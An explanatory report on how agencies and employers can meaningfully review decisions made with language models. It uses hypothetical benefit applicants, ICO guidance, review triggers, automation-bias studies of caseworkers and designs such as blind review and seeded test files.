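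An agency can therefore avoid its duty under Article 22C to explain why Ana was refused by adding an official to the process. If the official only clicks "confirm", the agency still has that duty but may believe it doesn't.

Ana could also lose her right to a review if the software applies fixed rules. Under the ICO's draft, software isn't making a decision when it only applies a rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a business accepts. An agency whose software applied a twelve-month rule to Ana's confirmed facts might therefore argue that Article 22C gave her no rights. That argument is weak, because the draft does cover software that uses profiling to evaluate a benefit claim, and a language model would still have extracted the facts. Offering reviews anyway would be safer, since the model can misread a payslip.

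### Which cases should go to a person?

The agency would save little work if officials decided every case afresh, so it needs a way to choose which cases they review. The table applies five possible triggers for review to Ana and to Dan, another hypothetical applicant. Dan has worked for fourteen months in two jobs, but the model counts only the second and refuses him on all 100 runs for having worked only six months.

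| Trigger | Does Ana's file go to an official? | Does Dan's? |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong refusal would do serious or lasting harm | Yes | Yes |
| Five runs don't all agree | Probably (83% chance) | No |
| The stated reasons conflict with the file | No, because she has worked for six months | Yes, if the check counts both jobs |
| A criterion calls for judgement | Yes, if the scheme asks whether she is "in hardship" | Yes, but the official might look only at hardship |
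| The applicant asks | Only if she asks | Only if he asks |

Of the triggers for human review, severity is the closest to the law. In the ICO's draft, refusing a benefit is a significant decision because it affects someone's legal rights, while recommending a film usually isn't. An organisation that can't confidently tell whom a decision would seriously affect should protect everyone. Losing access to work can be as serious as being refused a benefit. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts without human review from 2018 to 2022. The fine also covered insufficient information about profiling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed.

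The timing of the official's review should depend on whether the harm can be undone. A review afterwards may be enough if the agency can put things right quickly. But if Ana loses her flat because she can't pay the rent, a grant three months later won't get it back, so an official should consider a refusal like hers before the letter goes out. However, almost every refusal in a hardship scheme is serious, so this trigger produces a long queue without identifying which refusals are wrong. The agency could shorten the queue by issuing approvals immediately, but it would then need another way to find wrong approvals.

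Disagreement between runs does help to pick out doubtful cases. If p is the chance of refusal and the agency runs a file n times, the chance of getting a mixture of results is:

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

With five runs, the chance that the results disagree is 83 per cent for Ana and about 5 per cent for someone the system refuses 99 per cent of the time. Four extra runs usually cost much less than an official's time.

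But a model can give the same wrong answer on every run. Dan would get the same refusal however many times the model ran. This trigger would have missed the triage cases that GPT-5.2 got wrong on every run in the test by Janiszewski and colleagues. The trigger also stops working if the agency fixes the random seed.

Checking the stated reasons against the file could catch the error in Dan's refusal, since ordinary software can add up the dates on his payslips. A second language model doing this check may overlook his first job too. The agency could run the check on every file, but it wouldn't help Ana, because the reason given in her letter, that she has worked for six months, is correct.

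If a rule depends on whether someone is "in hardship", no calculation can settle the answer. Somebody has to be answerable for it, which is a good reason for an official to decide it from the start. However, criteria this open are common, and they are the ones officials are most likely to disagree about. The agency can reduce the burden by having the official decide only that question.

An applicant who asks for a review can provide information that no automatic trigger has. Dan knows about his first job, and one phone call might be enough to correct the record. But the ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* reports that employers almost always said rejected candidates rarely queried or contested a decision. The ICO couldn't tell why from its evidence. Some candidates may have accepted the result. Others had little information, such as a privacy policy that said only that screening "may be automated".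 One employer told candidates they could ask for human intervention but had no procedure for handling the requests. A small number of requests therefore doesn't prove that an agency makes few mistakes.

The best arrangement for Ana's scheme would combine several of these. An official would judge hardship in every case, software would check the facts in every letter, and an official would decide the case afresh whenever the runs disagreed on a refusal or the applicant asked for a review. The mistake in Dan's case could still be missed if the software check made the same mistake as the model and he didn't complain, so the agency should also have officials re-decide a random sample of cases.

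### How well do people catch a machine's mistakes?

The best-known critique of human oversight, Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies that call for it. Green argues that these policies expect people to do things that the evidence shows they can't do reliably, and that oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can buy a poor system because an official will check it, and then blame the official when the system goes wrong. In Ana's case, the promise of human review might have persuaded the agency to use a system that gives two answers.

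Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses the EU AI Act's explicit reference to this bias. Article 14 of the Act, another of the rules postponed to December 2027, covers human overseers' awareness of the bias and their ability to override an output.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) measured how much bad chatbot advice affected 125 caseworkers at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food assistance. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A control group of 31 saw only the questions, and the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion with each one. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53 to 100 per cent.

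The suggestions helped overall. The control group got 49 per cent of answers right, while the caseworkers with suggestions averaged 70 per cent. Even the chatbots that were right only 53 to 73 per cent of the time raised the caseworkers' average to 57 per cent.

The results were very different when the suggestion was wrong. The next table shows the share of correct answers on the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion.

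| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |
| 4 easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| 11 medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| 20 hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Most caseworkers knew the answers to the easy questions, but many answered incorrectly when given a wrong suggestion. There were only four easy questions, so the exact size of this drop in accuracy is uncertain, but accuracy fell at every level of difficulty.

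The caseworkers also couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. They said they followed about 70 per cent of suggestions, and Gosciak and colleagues found no significant difference between their agreement with good chatbots and with bad ones. Caseworkers also rejected good advice, scoring only 76 per cent with chatbots that were right at least 96 per cent of the time.

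A chatbot that is usually right improves a caseworker's answers on average. But a reviewer has to find the cases where the system is wrong, and those are the cases in which seeing its answer did the most harm. A reviewer who overrides the system too readily will also turn some correct decisions into mistakes.

Officials might do better than these caseworkers, who cover many different programmes and said that only about half the questions resembled their daily work. The caseworkers also had to choose from four or five answers, whereas Ana's reviewer chooses between two. But officials with applicants waiting might do worse, since the caseworkers had no queue and 37 per cent still failed a demanding test of whether they were reading the instructions carefully.

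A reviewer isn't necessarily more accurate than the model, even when the reviewer hasn't seen the model's advice. *Making Accurate Judgements in Child Welfare* asked 581 social workers and ChatGPT to make predictions about 12 anonymised referrals. ChatGPT did better than the average social worker on 11 of them, though the difference was not statistically significant. This weakens the case that review raises accuracy across the board. A stronger reason for review is that an official can hear what Ana has to add, apply the rules as the agency interprets them and answer for the result.

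### Rubber stamps in recruitment

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a UK government survey in which 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they checked automated outputs, 67 per cent said they did so significantly, and 2 per cent reported no oversight.

The ICO questioned 30 employers about recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Most thought their tools only supported decisions, because a manager looked at the scores and picked the candidates. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* found evidence that, in practice, the tools were often making the decisions. It describes a tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. A manager trained to review every candidate studies the green ones, considers some of the amber ones and glances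 at the red ones before rejecting them. Although the same manager clicks the button for all of them, the ICO considers the decisions about green candidates to be human and those about red candidates to be automated.

Because these employers believed people were deciding, they mostly hadn't provided the safeguards for automated decisions. Rejected candidates could therefore get neither real human involvement nor a right to review. The ICO expects employers to choose one or the other and to treat every candidate the same way.

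Rubber-stamping is especially harmful when a language model produces the scores, because rerunning the model can change the shortlist, as Ul Haq and colleagues found. If managers read only the top of the list, they don't review a candidate who ranked low by chance on one run, so they don't discover that another run would have put her near the top.

The ICO's *Key findings* describes a study of employers' procedures, not of what happened to candidates, so it can't show how many people employers wrongly rejected. The study also covered only 30 employers, too few to say how common the problem is.

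The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a similar view of oversight in September 2026, writing that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026, quoted by Crick). It wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need time and permission to disagree.

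The committee's test is demanding. In the experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, the system's output plainly shaped caseworkers' views, even though they had nothing to lose by disagreeing with it. The committee also called for an AI Bill. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it called for a duty to disclose when AI is used and explain what for. The government had two months to reply. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the deadline passed without any commitments.

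### Better ways to review

The simplest way to make a reviewer independent is to hide the system's answer until he has reached his own. Ana's agency could do it like this:

1. An official reads her file and writes down a decision and the ground for it.
2. The software then shows him the system's decision and reasons.
3. If the two decisions match, the agency issues his, with his reason.
4. If they differ, a second official decides without knowing which decision came from the system.

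None of the ICO's tests requires reviewers to decide before they see the model's suggestion, and Gosciak and colleagues didn't try this order. But caseworkers in their control group, who saw no suggestions, answered the 35 questions correctly 38 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion.

In an unstable case, the third step is less reassuring than it looks. A single run of the system will match the official's decision 70 per cent of the time if he refuses Ana and 30 per cent of the time if he approves her, so a match could be luck. The software should show him the split over many runs, so that he can see that the system's outputs don't firmly support either decision.

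A second reviewer helps less if both people see the system's answer first. Caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion gave a wrong answer about 81 per cent of the time. If two worked independently, both would be wrong about 66 per cent of the time (0.81²), so at least one would be right in 34 per cent of cases. That is below the 38 per cent that one caseworker achieved without a suggestion. The real figure for two would probably be lower, because some questions are hard for everyone. An agency that can afford two officials should therefore have at least one judge the file without seeing the system's answer.

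Agencies can also give reviewers a list of things to check, but if a model writes the list, it may repeat the model's mistakes. *Confirmation bias* (2025) gave some participants AI-generated guidelines for verifying an AI's answers on law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. One guideline rated a check as only medium priority and noted that the AI assistant "seems confident about this". Reviewers gain the most from catching confident mistakes, and Dan's refusal would look confident too.

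The ICO advises organisations to track how often reviewers change decisions, because frequent changes may point to a fault in the system. A low rate is harder to interpret. Suppose two agencies each review 1,000 refusals and overturn nine:

| | Wrong refusals | Overturned | Wrong refusals that stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency A, with careless reviewers | 50 | 9 | 41 |
| Agency B, with careful reviewers | 10 | 9 | 1 |

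Both agencies report that they overturned 0.9 per cent of refusals, but Agency A leaves 41 people without a grant they should have had. An agency can tell which case it is in by adding test files with known mistakes to the queue and counting how many the reviewers find. Agency A's reviewers would find about one in five.

Spot checks also help, though they don't satisfy the right to a review. An agency can pick 100 refusals at random and have officials decide them again without seeing the model's output. If 5 per cent of refusals are wrong and the officials recognise only 38 per cent of the mistakes, they have an 85 per cent chance of finding at least one. They might find Dan's mistake, which rerunning the model would never reveal. The sample should include approvals too, since people who wrongly received a grant have no reason to complain.

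### Cost, delay and disagreement among reviewers

Proper review takes time. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* argues that an organisation wouldn't need the automation if it had enough staff to review decisions carefully enough to justify each one as their own. The ICO gives the example of a company with about 10,000 applications for 100 jobs. Five minutes is barely enough to read an application, let alone decide it afresh, but spending that long on each of the 9,900 rejections would still take 825 hours, or 22 weeks of one person's full-time work.

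AI advice may not shorten the work either. In the study by Gosciak and colleagues, caseworkers took a median of about 37 seconds per question with a suggestion and 38 without one. If an agency expects large savings from adding advice to each case, those savings may depend on officials no longer reading the file.

The argument against reviewing every decision in full is strong, but it doesn't rule out having officials review only the open questions, or only the refusals where the runs disagree. If so many cases need a person that the savings disappear, that is good evidence the system isn't suitable for these decisions.

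Review delays mainly affect people whose cases the system got wrong. Someone who should have received the grant may wait a month for a review, or three if the agency finds the request complex. Involving an official before the decision avoids sending a wrong decision letter but makes every applicant wait. Where the scheme allows, the agency could make an interim payment to an applicant in urgent need, so that winning the review still helps her.

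Reviewers also disagree with one another. In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), people who had dealt with US food assistance said caseworkers interpreted the same policies inconsistently, which made it hard to predict how their circumstances would count. A review may therefore give Ana no better chance of winning than another run of the model.

If each official writes down the reason for a decision, a manager who compares the files can see that one official counts a sister's help as income and another doesn't. The agency can then decide whether such help counts and reopen the cases that were decided the other way.
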